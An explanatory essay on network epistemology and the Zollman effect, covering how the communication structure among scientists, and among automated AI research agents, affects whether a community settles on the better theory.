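# Network epistemology and the Zollman effect: how results should flow among scientists and AI research agents

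## Scientists as a network that tests rival theories

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members believe. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all work on it, mostly with mathematical models and computer simulations, and sometimes with experiments on people. A standard example is a scientific community, whose members run experiments, hear about some of their colleagues' experiments and change their minds accordingly. A modeller can hold the people fixed, vary who hears from whom, and count how often the community ends up with the better theory.

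In some models, researchers should not share every result instantly, because a community in which everyone sees everything can settle too early on the worse of two theories (premature convergence). A community whose members each hear from only a few colleagues is slower but more often right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found this pattern, known as the Zollman effect, by simulating small groups of scientists. He describes it in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* as a trade-off between speed and reliability.

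Human scientists rarely face the question in isolation, because their results usually take months to reach print. An automated researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help, can send a result to other agents within minutes, so somebody has to decide which agents receive it. Developers already make that decision for very large groups. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Agents could message only others in their own group, and OpenAI later had another AI system gather the most useful insights from each group and share them with the other groups.

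### Two treatments

A simple example is a group of doctors who treat the same disease. They have used an old treatment for years and know its success rate. A new treatment has just appeared, and it is either better or worse than the old one. Each doctor chooses a treatment, gives it to some patients, sees how they do, and chooses again. In Zollman's version, further work with the old treatment may improve its delivery or reduce its side effects, but the doctors learn nothing from it about which treatment cures more people.

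The doctors face a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs, where they can learn about an option only by trying it. The term comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler with two machines wants to play the one that pays better, but can find out which it is only by spending coins on both. Exploitation means using the option that looks best so far. Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, with the risk that it may turn out to be the worse one.

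A doctor's credence in the claim that the new treatment is better is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule fixes how a result should change that number. Take a doctor with a credence of 0.66 who tries the new treatment and gets a slightly discouraging result, one that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Her new credence is the probability that the treatment is better and gives this result, divided by the total probability of this result:

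(0.66 × 0.4) / (0.66 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.6) = 0.264 / 0.468 ≈ 0.56

She is less sure now, but she still thinks the new treatment is probably better. A second result of the same kind lowers her credence in that to 0.46.

Her next choice depends on her policy. Many of the models assume a greedy agent, which always tries the option it currently thinks best and never experiments for information alone. A greedy doctor continues with the new treatment at 0.56 and goes back to the old one at 0.46. Her choice is hard to fault, since each patient gets the care she believes is better. But a single encouraging result, as strong as one of the discouraging ones, would put her back at 0.56, and she can't get that result without using the new treatment.

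The arithmetic is the same whether the second bad result came from her own ward or from a colleague's. But she can learn of a colleague's result only if the two are in contact, so the group's behaviour depends on who is in contact with whom.

### Who sees whose results

Modellers draw a communication network with agents as points and a link between any two agents that see each other's results. Three shapes are common. In a complete network, every agent sees every other agent's results. In a cycle, the agents form a ring and each sees only its two neighbours' results. A wheel is a cycle with one more agent at the hub, which exchanges results with all the others. A network's density is the share of all possible links that it contains.

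| Network | Links among 10 agents | Density with 10 agents | Density with n agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 10 | 0.22 | 2/(n − 1) |
| Wheel | 18 | 0.40 | 4/n |
| Complete | 45 | 1 | 1 |

The difference in links between a complete network and a cycle grows quickly with size. Among 10,000 agents, a complete network has almost 50 million links and a cycle has 10,000, which gives the cycle a density of 0.0002.

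In the simplest models, linked scientists share only their results. A doctor on a cycle, or ring, updates on results from her own patients and those of her two neighbours. She does not pass on her neighbours' results or infer anything when a neighbour switches treatments, even though the switch hints at what that neighbour has seen. Results from the far side of the ring therefore affect her only indirectly, by changing which treatments the doctors in between choose to try. This makes a sparse network equally slow to spread good and misleading results.

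### Evidence that somebody has to produce

Suppose the new treatment is better, but every doctor's credence that it is better has dropped below one half. They all use the old treatment, so nobody produces evidence about the new one, their credences stop changing, and the community never returns to the better treatment. This can happen even if every doctor reasons well and hides nothing. A short run of unlucky results is enough if it reaches everyone who was still willing to try the new treatment.

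Zollman argues that the doctors are trapped because they must gather the evidence themselves, and using the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one. If either condition were removed, they could correct their mistake. For example, if a hospital abroad kept using the new treatment regardless of what these doctors believed, they would keep receiving its results and would eventually discover their error.

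The danger also comes only from underrating a new treatment. Doctors who overrate a bad new treatment will use it, and using it produces data that count against it, so in Zollman's model a community always returns to the old treatment when the old one is better. Doctors who underrate a good new treatment stop using it, so they produce no data that could correct them. Other doctors can correct them by continuing with the new treatment for a time. This temporary mix of treatments, which the literature calls transient diversity, has to last long enough to test both and still end in agreement.

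By contrast, if the trials are over and ten hospitals each hold the records of fifty patients who received the new treatment, the doctors should pool all five hundred records. A hospital that sees only some of them has a worse estimate, and the community gains nothing in return, because no belief formed now can change which records exist. The case for limiting communication must therefore rest on the link between what researchers believe and what they test next.

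Pooling opinions is less simple than pooling records, but the problem it creates is of a different kind. Zollman's handbook chapter *Beliefs and Social Networks* surveys the linear pooling model, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with an average of its neighbours' beliefs. The agents end up counting the same opinions many times, especially those of well-connected agents, so the hub of a wheel network gets far too much weight. If all agents start out equally reliable, the group does best when everyone has the same number of links, as in both the sparse cycle and the complete network. People do not follow this model closely. In one experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), groups on a small-world network, where most links are local and a few reach far, made smaller errors than groups on a complete network, contrary to the model's prediction.

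### Information cascades

Sharing can also do harm when everyone receives evidence without having to gather it. Economists described such a case, called an information cascade, in the early 1990s. It looks like premature convergence but has a different mechanism.

Zollman explains it with a bag of red and blue marbles. People in a line take turns privately drawing a few marbles and then announcing whether the bag holds more red or more blue. Each person has heard the earlier announcements but has not seen the earlier draws, and each is rewarded if their own answer is correct. Suppose everyone draws three marbles and you are fourth in line. You have drawn two blue and one red, but the three people before you all said "red".

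The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Added to your one red and two blues, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so this announcement alone tips you towards red. The second person had also heard "red" before answering and might have said "red" while holding two blues, so their answer rules out little more than a draw of three blues. The third announcement adds little more. You say "red", and the people after you can't tell from your answer that your own draw pointed to blue.

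The example doesn't specify the make-up of the bag, so suppose it is two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, with even odds, and people return their marbles after each draw. Your own marbles then put your credence in "mostly red" at 0.33. The first announcement of "red" raises it to 0.59, the second to 0.66 and the third to 0.73. Once five people in a row have said "red", their announcements outweigh even a draw of three blues. The sixth person and everyone after that therefore say "red" whatever they draw, so their announcements carry no information. If the bag is mostly blue, the first five will all say "red" about one time in sixteen. A thousand people may then hold overwhelming evidence for blue between them, yet everyone from the sixth onward gives the wrong answer.

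This depends on a limit to how much one person can learn in private. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that the group eventually finds the right answer if someone can occasionally get a private signal strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements.

Laboratory groups largely behave as the theory predicts, making poor use of their combined information. Individuals depart from the theory in two opposite ways. Anderson and Holt (1997) and Hung and Plott (2001) saw some subjects follow their own draw against the announcements, which helps later subjects by giving them new information. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2010) found that subjects give too much credit to announcements late in a cascade, and do not always break the cascade even when their own draw is strong enough to justify it.

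In both cascades and premature convergence, careful reasoners go wrong as a group, and what is sensible for each member is bad for the rest. The two failures need opposite remedies. The people drawing marbles fail because they see one another's conclusions but not the marbles. If they showed their marbles, a long line of them would almost never be wrong, so they need to share more. Doctors who already publish every patient record in full can still abandon the better treatment, because they never produced the evidence that would have saved it. Anyone who runs a research community therefore has to know which failure threatens it.

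### Automated researchers as agents in the model

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception or flattery, with one team per problem. Each agent reads a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of everything its team has tried, picks a method, writes it up, trains a small model for about half an hour and sends the model to a separate program for scoring. The score and the code then go to a forum that all five agents read, and the agent starts again. The teams tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem in at most 48 hours. The agents are much like the doctors. They choose their own experiments based on earlier results, they learn how well a method works only by training with it, and each team is a complete network. Agents also tend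 to follow up the leading results. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) report a run of nearly twelve days with 13 agents, in which 194 of the 232 results that set a new record drew follow-up work from another agent within six hours.

The likeness has limits. These agents choose among a huge number of possible methods, many of them variations on one another, so their task is more like searching a rugged landscape, a space of possible solutions with many local peaks, where small improvements can lead to a dead end. Agents that run on the same language model are also prone to correlated errors, meaning that several of them tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues' teams had a verifier, a test or score that reliably shows whether one result is better than another. The doctors have only noisy trials, and many automated researchers lack a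 verifier too. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran groups of agents on problems in optimization theory and several physical sciences, and they estimate that a full review of a few weeks' output would take them months. A developer can also cut all the links, which no scientific community has ever seriously had the option to do. In these independent runs, the agents work on the same task without seeing one another's results, and the developer keeps the best result.

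## How full sharing of results can settle a community on the worse theory

Zollman begins with a case small enough to work out by hand. Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, must choose between an old treatment and a new one. Their credences that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. All four are greedy, so A and B work on the old treatment while C and D try the new one.

The new treatment is better, but C and D both have bad luck. Each gets a slightly discouraging result of the same strength as in the earlier example (a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse). The effect on the group is easiest to follow in odds (a credence divided by one minus that credence). One such result multiplies a researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and two multiply them by 4/9.

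When the four meet and report their results, their credences become 0.1796, 0.2992, 0.3163 and 0.4632. Nobody thinks the new treatment is better any more, so nobody tries it again. The chance that C and D both get a bad result from the better treatment is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so about one such community in six would give it up after one round of tests.

The outcome depends on D. Her own bad result would have left her at 0.564 (Zollman's preprint has 0.5621, apparently a slip), so without C's report she would have run a second round of tests. She would not see that report in a ring of four with C and D on opposite sides, where each has only A and B as neighbours. A and B would still see both bad results, but C and D would each see only their own.

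| Researcher | Starting credence | Treatment tried | Credence after full sharing | Credence on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D now carries on alone. If each of her later results is encouraging with probability 0.6 and discouraging with probability 0.4, there is a one in three chance that her credence never drops below one half. Once she has had three more encouraging results than discouraging ones, B returns to the new treatment, and B's results then reach C. The ring therefore keeps the better treatment in use in at least a third of the cases where full sharing would end its use at once. But if C and D were neighbours, D would see both results and stop, as she does under full sharing.

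### Bala and Goyal's model

Zollman took the general model from *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), in which the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal asked when people who learn from their own and their neighbours' experience will all end up with the best option. A farmer deciding whether to plant a new crop is in much the same position as a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a new drug.

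The working-paper version, Bala and Goyal (1996), *Learning from Neighbors*, contains a simple case with two states of the world and two actions. In medical terms, the old treatment cures a patient with probability 1/2 in both states, so its results are no evidence about which state is the real one. The new treatment cures a patient with probability π > 1/2 in the good state and 1 − π in the bad state. The agents know these probabilities but not which state they are in.

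Each agent has a credence μ that the state is good. In every round she uses the new treatment if μ is above 1/2 and the old one if it is below. She then sees her own outcome and her neighbours' outcomes, and updates by Bayes' rule. If she has seen s cures and f failures with the new treatment in that round, her odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (π / (1 − π))^(s − f)

The formula does not use outcomes of the old treatment. With π = 0.6, one failure multiplies the odds by 2/3, so it counts as much as a bad result in Zollman's example.

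Unlike ideal reasoners, Bala and Goyal's agents look only one round ahead and draw no conclusions from their neighbours' choices. An ideal reasoner would have to work out whether to leave the burden of testing to others, and what her neighbours' choices implied about results she could not see. Bala and Goyal left this reasoning out to isolate the effect of the network, and because they judged that it would make the mathematics unmanageable.

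Their first theorem is that all agents in a connected network get the same average payoff in the long run. A network is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of agents. An agent who uses a treatment forever reveals its true success rate to her neighbours, and a neighbour who can see that it beats her own treatment will switch. The same applies to that neighbour's neighbours, and so on along the chain. Since one treatment is better than the other, equal payoffs mean that everyone ends up using the same treatment, which may be the worse one.

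Any finite community can settle on the worse theory. Some number of failures in a row, say T, would make even its most optimistic member give up on the better one. There is a small but positive chance that every agent has T failures in the first T rounds, in which case they all give up. Bala and Goyal therefore turned to infinite societies, where it is possible to guarantee that the community settles on the better theory.

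### The line and the royal family

Bala and Goyal considered infinitely many agents in a line, each of whom sees only the agent on either side. They proved that this society settles on the better treatment with probability 1 if infinitely many of its members start out sufficiently optimistic about it.

The proof relies on there being agents who never see enough failures, in their own tests or their neighbours', to abandon the new treatment. If π = 0.6, the chance that an agent's failures with the new treatment never outnumber her cures, at any point in an endless series of tests, is 1/3. The chance that this holds for her and both her neighbours is 1/27. If it does, and she started with a credence above one half, the evidence she sees never counts against the new treatment on balance, so she never stops using it.

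Agents three places apart on the line have no neighbours in common, and neither sees the other's results. Bala and Goyal call such agents locally independent, because the luck around one is unrelated to the luck around the other. Among 100 of them, the chance that none has this kind of luck is (26/27)^100, or about 2%. With infinitely many, it is zero. A single agent who persists with the better theory is enough to bring the whole line to it, because her neighbours keep seeing her results until they adopt it too, and then their neighbours see theirs.

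Now suppose the same line has a "royal family", a few agents whom everybody observes (five in Bala and Goyal's example). Every agent starts out favouring the new treatment, but not too strongly, which for π = 0.6 means a credence between 0.5 and 0.69. In the first round, everyone uses the new treatment, and about 60% of the infinitely many patients recover.

But there is a chance of 0.4^5, or about 1%, that all five members of the royal family see their patients fail to recover. An ordinary agent then knows of five failures and at most three cures, from her own patient and those of her two neighbours. Those two or more extra failures multiply her odds by 4/9 or less, which brings any credence that started below 0.69 under one half. Every agent abandons the new treatment in the second round, so no further evidence about it ever appears. The society produces an unlimited number of cures in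 the first round, but each agent sees only a few of them, and everyone sees the same five failures.

The extra links have made this society worse off, but that result depends partly on how similar the agents' opinions are. Bala and Goyal showed that the royal family does no lasting harm if the society contains people of every degree of confidence, including some so sure of the new treatment that hardly any run of failures would stop them from using it.

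Agents who reason in more sophisticated ways can fail too. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) adapted the royal-family network to a model of strategic agents, who plan ahead and take one another's behaviour into account. They found that these agents can also fail to learn the truth if each one's private evidence is limited in strength.

### Cycle, wheel and complete network

Zollman saw two obstacles to applying this to science. The guarantee for the line holds only for infinite groups, and real communities are finite. A royal family also adds links and gives some agents far more of them than others, so either change might be causing the harm.

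Zollman's 2007 simulations separate the effect of unequal links from the effect of more links. The cycle is a finite counterpart of the line, the wheel adds a "royal family" of one scientist whose results everyone sees, and the complete network has many more links but spreads them equally. If inequality were what led communities to settle on the worse theory, the complete network should do as well as the cycle.

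Zollman made the new treatment the better one and gave each agent a random starting credence, between 0 and 1, that it was better. In each round, the agents chose a treatment, observed results and updated their credences. A run ended in failure when every agent was using the old treatment, or in success when every agent's credence was above 0.9999. A reversal after success was possible, but so unlikely that he ignored it. He ran each network 10,000 times at each size, with groups of up to about ten agents, and every run ended in either success or failure.

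The two treatments were hard to tell apart. The old one worked half the time and the new one 50.1% of the time, and each doctor ran 1,000 trials per round, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor report in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). On average the new treatment cures 501 patients in 1,000, but chance typically moves that number by about 16 in either direction. In about 46% of batches, the new treatment cures fewer than 500 patients and looks worse than the old one. A doctor whose credence that the new treatment is better starts at 0.51 and who sees 485 cures in 1,000 drops to 0.48 and goes back to the old treatment.

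At every network size Zollman tried, the cycle was the most reliable, the wheel came second and the complete network, where all agents share their results with each other, came last. In a later replication with ten agents, the community failed to settle on the better treatment about 3% of the time on the cycle and about 11% of the time on the complete network.

The complete network links everyone to everyone, so no member has the hub's privileged position, yet this network performs worst. This suggests that the number of links causes the poor performance.

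Zollman warned readers not to take the absolute success rates too seriously, because they depend on how much the two treatments differ in effectiveness. He expected the three networks to rank in the same order whatever the difference, but Rosenstock and colleagues later disputed this.

### All the small networks

Three network shapes give only limited support for a general claim, so Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six agents, again with 10,000 runs each. He counted networks as the same if they differed only in which agent held which position, which left 112 different ways to connect six agents.

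Among the networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape, with denser networks finding the better treatment less often. Only the clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, significantly improved the prediction. More clustered networks succeeded less often, as the four-researcher example suggests. When neighbours share most of their sources, the same unlucky batch of results reaches all of them, and they are likely to abandon the better treatment together.

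Zollman also measured how unequally links were distributed in each network and found no correlation with success. This supports his view that the wheel's hub does harm by adding links. But it does not fully answer the worry about the royal family, because an agent in a network of six can have at most five neighbours, whereas Bala and Goyal's family reaches an unlimited number of people at once.

The shape of a network matters as well as its density. *Ignorance in Social Networks (2023)* reports simulations on Zollman's set-up in which networks with the same overall connectivity but different shapes differed in how long ignorance persisted. Someone who designs a network therefore has to decide where the links go as well as how many there should be.

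In four of the five most accurate networks in Zollman's survey, removing any one link would have split the group in two. The five fastest were all complete networks or within three links of being complete. No network is on both lists, which is the clearest sign in his data that a community can't pick a network that is both the most accurate and the fastest.

### Why sparse networks hold on longer

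To find out what protects the sparse networks, Zollman compared the complete network of six with the most accurate network of six over 100 runs. He found the sparse network had more "inertia", which took two forms.

One direct effect of having fewer links is that fewer agents switch treatments after a disappointing round, because fewer of them see the bad results. When the agents using the new treatment got worse results than expected, about four times as many agents switched in the complete network as in the sparse one.

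The other shows up when only one agent is still using the new treatment. The complete network was almost three times as likely as the sparse one to have no users left in the next round. In both networks only one new piece of evidence arrives, and the last user sees it, so the number of links can't directly explain this difference. The last user in the complete network must already have been closer to giving up.

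In a complete network, all the agents have seen the same evidence, and their credences differ only because they started from different places. If that evidence was bad enough to make the other five abandon the better theory, it has also lowered the sixth agent's credence to just above one half. In a sparse network, the results that discouraged the others may never have reached her. She can be the last one using the theory and still be fairly confident in it, so it takes more than one bad batch of results to make her stop.

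These figures come from only 100 runs and two networks, so the "four times" and "three times" are rough estimates. But the mechanism follows from the way the agents update.

### The trade of speed for reliability

In the simulations, the complete network reached the truth fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle. The gap widened as groups grew. A larger complete network needs fewer rounds because everyone receives more data each round, while a larger cycle needs more because information has further to travel.

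By a rough calculation, when the success rates are 0.5 and 0.501, an agent needs results from about 1.15 million patients to move from even odds to a credence of 0.9999. If ten doctors each treat 1,000 patients per round with the new treatment and share all their results, this takes about 115 rounds. On a cycle, each doctor sees three batches a round instead of ten, so she needs about 380 rounds even if all of them use the new treatment from the start. In practice it takes longer, because some doctors start with the old treatment and must first be persuaded to switch.

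Among the six-agent networks, success rates all fell between 0.80 and 0.90, while the average time to success ranged from about 200 to 1,400 rounds. Among the more reliable of these networks, a slightly higher success rate could take many more rounds to achieve.

All of these figures come from runs in which the new treatment was better, so they make removing links look more favorable than it is. When the old treatment is better, removing links only delays the community's return to it. If a new treatment is as likely to be worse as better, the cycle's advantage with ten agents falls from eight percentage points to four, and the community learns more slowly whichever treatment is better.

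If a community needs the right answer however long it takes, Zollman would limit the flow of results without ever splitting the network. If time is short, or if the initial estimates are probably close to the truth, he would connect people more fully. The choice also depends on what happens during the delay. While doctors connected in a ring slowly reach agreement, some patients get the worse treatment, and a measure based only on the final answer doesn't count them.

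Zollman did claim one advantage over an older account of how science keeps some people working on theories that most scientists consider unpromising. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had credited the reward system. Credit goes to whoever succeeds first, so an ambitious scientist may do well to pursue an idea she believes is wrong, because she will have few rivals if it turns out to be right. The advantage of Zollman's model is that each researcher pursues the theory she thinks best, and their choices differ because they have seen different evidence.

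### Which assumptions do the work

Some features of the model matter less than they seem to. For instance, the doctors unrealistically consider only two possible success rates for the new treatment. Zollman reported in 2007 that a less restrictive model led to similar conclusions, and he published such a model in 2010. The argument depends on four other assumptions, and the example of the four researchers can show what each one contributes.

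The researchers are greedy, meaning that each chooses the treatment she currently expects to work better and gives no weight to what she might learn from the other. Under Bala and Goyal's success rates with π = 0.6, D's final credence of 0.4632 means that she expects the new treatment to cure 49.3% of patients, against 50% for the old one. She abandons it to avoid an expected loss of less than one cure per hundred patients. If the new treatment is in fact better, her decision leads to ten fewer cures per hundred patients from then on. A researcher who gave any real weight to what she might learn would accept the small expected loss and run more tests, and so would a group that planned its tests together.

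The community also learns nothing about the new drug by using the old one. If both drugs worked by the same biological mechanism, results with the old drug would keep shifting opinions about the new one, and the community could discover its mistake without anyone trying the new drug again.

Noisy evidence makes a shared mistake likely. Suppose C's and D's tests had been much more reliable, so that a bad result had a probability of 0.1 if the new treatment was better and 0.9 if it was worse. The chance of two misleading results would then be 1% instead of 16%. Hiding C's result from D would no longer help, because D's own bad result would lower her credence in the new treatment from 0.66 to 0.18, enough to make her stop. The ring helps only when a single result is too weak to make D stop but several together are strong enough.

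Finally, the model has no newcomers, so once everyone has given up the new treatment, nobody tries it again. In a real community, a fifth researcher might join with a credence of 0.8. After she read both bad reports, her credence would still be 0.64, so she would try the new treatment, and the other four would again receive results about it.

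## Why temporary disagreement helps a community

In 2010 Zollman published a version of his model in which agents differ in both their opinions and how firmly they hold them. He introduced it with a case in which, by his account, medicine dropped a correct theory for about thirty years.

### The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers

The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the major cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. Two bacteriologists proposed a bacterial cause in 1875, and the rival theory, that excess acid causes ulcers, appeared at almost the same time. In Zollman's account, both theories had supporters until 1954, when the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there. He attributed earlier sightings to contamination. His staining method was poor at detecting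 *H. pylori*, but most researchers turned to the acid theory.

A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

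Scientists who read Palmer's study had good reason to work on acid, and Zollman did not accuse anyone of bad science. The problem was that so many people read it. If the study had been less well known, some scientists might have kept looking for bacteria.

The history may be wrong, however. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only included them in a list. So few researchers were considering bacteria before Palmer's study that it could hardly have ended that line of research.

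Radomski and colleagues describe other reasons for the decline of the bacterial hypothesis. Early researchers blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their findings. Surgeons had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. A wartime rise in ulcers among soldiers drew attention to stress. Many doctors thought that several causes acted together, so they did not see a simple choice between acid and bacteria.

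The search covered one decade and one database, so it can't establish when interest in bacteria faded. An earlier misleading report may have spread too widely, but nobody has shown that. The ulcer case is still an example of a community neglecting a good hypothesis, but it is no longer good evidence that too much communication caused the neglect. A better example may be hard to find. Radomski and colleagues point out that a widely read mistake also has more readers who might notice it. A 1940 paper that Palmer cited, for instance, had already warned about his kind of stain. They add that scientists usually respond to such a result with a controversy, in which both theories survive.

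### Weak and firm beliefs

The doctors in the 2010 model no longer know the old treatment's success rate, and either treatment's rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A doctor's belief about a treatment takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve over all the possible success rates whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Her best estimate is the mean of the curve, α / (α + β). When she learns of s cures among n patients, she adds s to α and the n − s failures to β:

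new estimate = (α + s) / (α + β + n)

So α and β act like the numbers of cures and failures she remembers from earlier patients, although these patients are imaginary at the start. Suppose three doctors all estimate a treatment's success rate at 0.5, and all then see eight cures in twelve patients.

| Starting α and β | Starting estimate | α and β after the results | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
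| 4 and 4 | 0.50 | 12 and 8 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 18 and 14 | 0.56 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 58 and 54 | 0.52 |

The doctor who starts with 50 and 50 behaves as if she had already treated 100 patients, so another twelve barely change her mind. Zollman calls such beliefs extreme because new evidence changes them so little, even though her opinion of the treatment is as moderate as the others'.

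In the simulations the true success rates were 0.5 and 0.499, and each doctor treated 1,000 patients per round. Zollman counted a run as a success only if every doctor favoured the better treatment after 10,000 rounds. The doctors were still greedy, but a community that had settled on the worse treatment could now recover if its results were bad enough to make the abandoned treatment look better.

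Zollman first drew each starting α and β at random between 0 and 4, so that a single batch of results would outweigh them. The cycle, wheel and complete network ranked in the same order as in 2007, and denser networks again did worse on average among all possible networks of up to six agents. The Zollman effect therefore does not depend on doctors considering only two possible success rates.

### Stubborn agents

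Zollman then took groups of seven doctors and made them more stubborn by raising the upper limit for α and β. A limit of 1,000 changed little. At about 3,000 the three networks did almost equally well, and at much higher limits the complete network was by far the best. Stubborn doctors do not give up a treatment after one bad round, so the group keeps testing both. On a complete network they also see every result, which is enough to bring them to agreement eventually.

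Stubbornness did harm on the cycle. A doctor might put the better treatment's success rate at 0.25 and the other's at its true value of 0.499. If her α and β for the better treatment are 1 and 3, and the results she hears match its true rate of 0.5, she needs results from about 1,000 patients to change her mind, which one neighbour can supply in a single round. If her α and β are 2,000 and 6,000, she needs results from about two million. If her neighbours all used the better treatment, the six on a complete network would supply these in about 330 rounds, while the two on a cycle would need about 1,000. But her neighbours may be just as stubborn in favour of the worse treatment, and then she hears nothing about the better one.

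Many of these stubborn, sparsely connected groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds of experiments. Some might have agreed with more time, but Zollman thought 10,000 rounds was already extreme and counted these groups as failures.

A community can thus avoid settling too early if its members see few of each other's results or are hard to persuade, but if both are true, it stays divided for too long. Zollman therefore made transient diversity the aim. Once the evidence shows which treatment is better, continued disagreement only means that some patients get the worse one.

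### Other ways to delay agreement

In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Pérez Velilla, Werling and Smaldino (2024) argue that temporary diversity also helps groups solve many problems other than bandit problems. They reviewed six families of models, including models of biological evolution and of learning within firms. They propose that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer will improve the solution it finally adopts, though the group will take longer to reach it.

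One such mechanism is behavioural inertia, a reluctance to switch unless the alternative is much better. Another is noisy copying. In *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, Boroomand and Smaldino (2022) simulated agents that searched a rugged landscape and copied one another's solutions imperfectly. For each element, the agent either copied it correctly or kept its own version. Final solutions improved as the error rate rose, up to 50%, the highest rate they tried. A faulty copy is a mixture of two solutions, so copying no longer makes everyone alike. Inertia also helped in their simulations.

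A group can also start from a wider range of solutions, as larger teams tend to do anyway. In a model by Gomez and Lazer (2019), varied starting points helped most when like-minded agents were neighbours, because each cluster could agree internally while the whole group stayed diverse.

Funders can give most of their money to the favoured theory and reserve some for the alternatives. Tests of the alternatives then continue even when every result is public, and nobody has to change their beliefs. Agents that sometimes test an option they think is worse have a similar effect.

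The proposed principle applies only to problems that are too hard for one agent to solve alone, where everyone has the same goal and can agree on which of two solutions is better. It concerns the variety of solutions being tested, not the variety of people in the group. In a meta-analysis of work teams by Joshi and Roh (2009), differences in members' jobs within the organisation were the only kind of diversity that consistently went with better performance.

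*Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* describes a simulation in which different learning strategies alone did not bring the expected benefit. The benefits that earlier work credited to a variety of methods could instead have come from a moderate unwillingness to conform, which is closer to Zollman's stubbornness.

The benefits of these mechanisms also do not simply add up. Several studies in Pérez Velilla and colleagues' review found that well-connected networks do better than sparse ones once something else maintains diversity. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares network density with community size, the strength of starting beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties, and concludes that cutting links is only one of five ways to avoid premature convergence. The case for a sparse network therefore depends on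 whether the alternatives are available and what drawbacks they have.

### What scientists can't do and software agents can

In 2023 the philosophers Wu and O'Connor considered which of these mechanisms should be used in practice, and advised against slowing communication among scientists in general. Doing so would require fewer conferences and slower publication, which conflicts with the academic norm of sharing results. It might also divide the community permanently, and on easy problems it would lose time for very little gain. They do see a use for brief isolation as a check on errors, as when four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project each produced an image of a black hole separately before comparing them.

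They don't recommend encouraging stubbornness either, because people's psychology is hard to change on purpose and scientists who hold out against a well-founded consensus can damage public trust.

Other mechanisms that prolong disagreement are unjust. Wu modelled a community in which a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results. The dominant group has less evidence, so its members disagree for longer and test more options. The marginalised group sees all the tests and finds the truth more often than it would in a fair community, but its members may get little credit. A company that reads public research and hides its own has a similar advantage. Wu and O'Connor want to end both practices by promoting the work of marginalised scholars and requiring companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay.

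They are more hopeful about funders, although scientists choose their own topics and a laboratory can't easily replace its equipment. A researcher who takes on an unpopular theory also risks her career, so they suggest compensating her. When experts disagree about which theories are promising, funders could use a lottery weighted towards the favoured ones. In medicine, however, doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, so a funder can't keep a treatment in use after almost everyone has lost faith in it.

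Many of these objections don't apply to software agents. A developer can assign an automated researcher to an unpopular theory, and the agent has no career to lose if the theory fails. The developer can also pause the exchange of results among agents for an afternoon without delaying journal publication. An agent can change topics quickly, at least if its experiments need no special equipment. The developer might be able to tell each agent how much evidence to require before it switches, if the agents follow such instructions reliably.

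But patients are owed the same good treatment no matter who designs the trial, and testing a bad theory still takes time and money. A developer may also be no better than a funder at judging how hard a problem is or which theories deserve more work. Varied starting beliefs could be harder to arrange among AI agents than among people, because copies of one model may all start with much the same opinion.

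Assigning tasks looks like the best option, because it allows everyone to share all their results. Suppose ten doctors on a complete network have all lost faith in the better treatment, but one has instructions to keep using it. With the earlier success rates of 0.5 and 0.501 and 1,000 patients per round, her results alone would raise a colleague's credence that the treatment is better from even odds to 0.9999 in about 1,150 rounds. In practice the change would be quicker, since the others would resume testing the treatment once they favoured it again. A sparse network may still help automated researchers that choose their own experiments, as Chen and colleagues' agents do.

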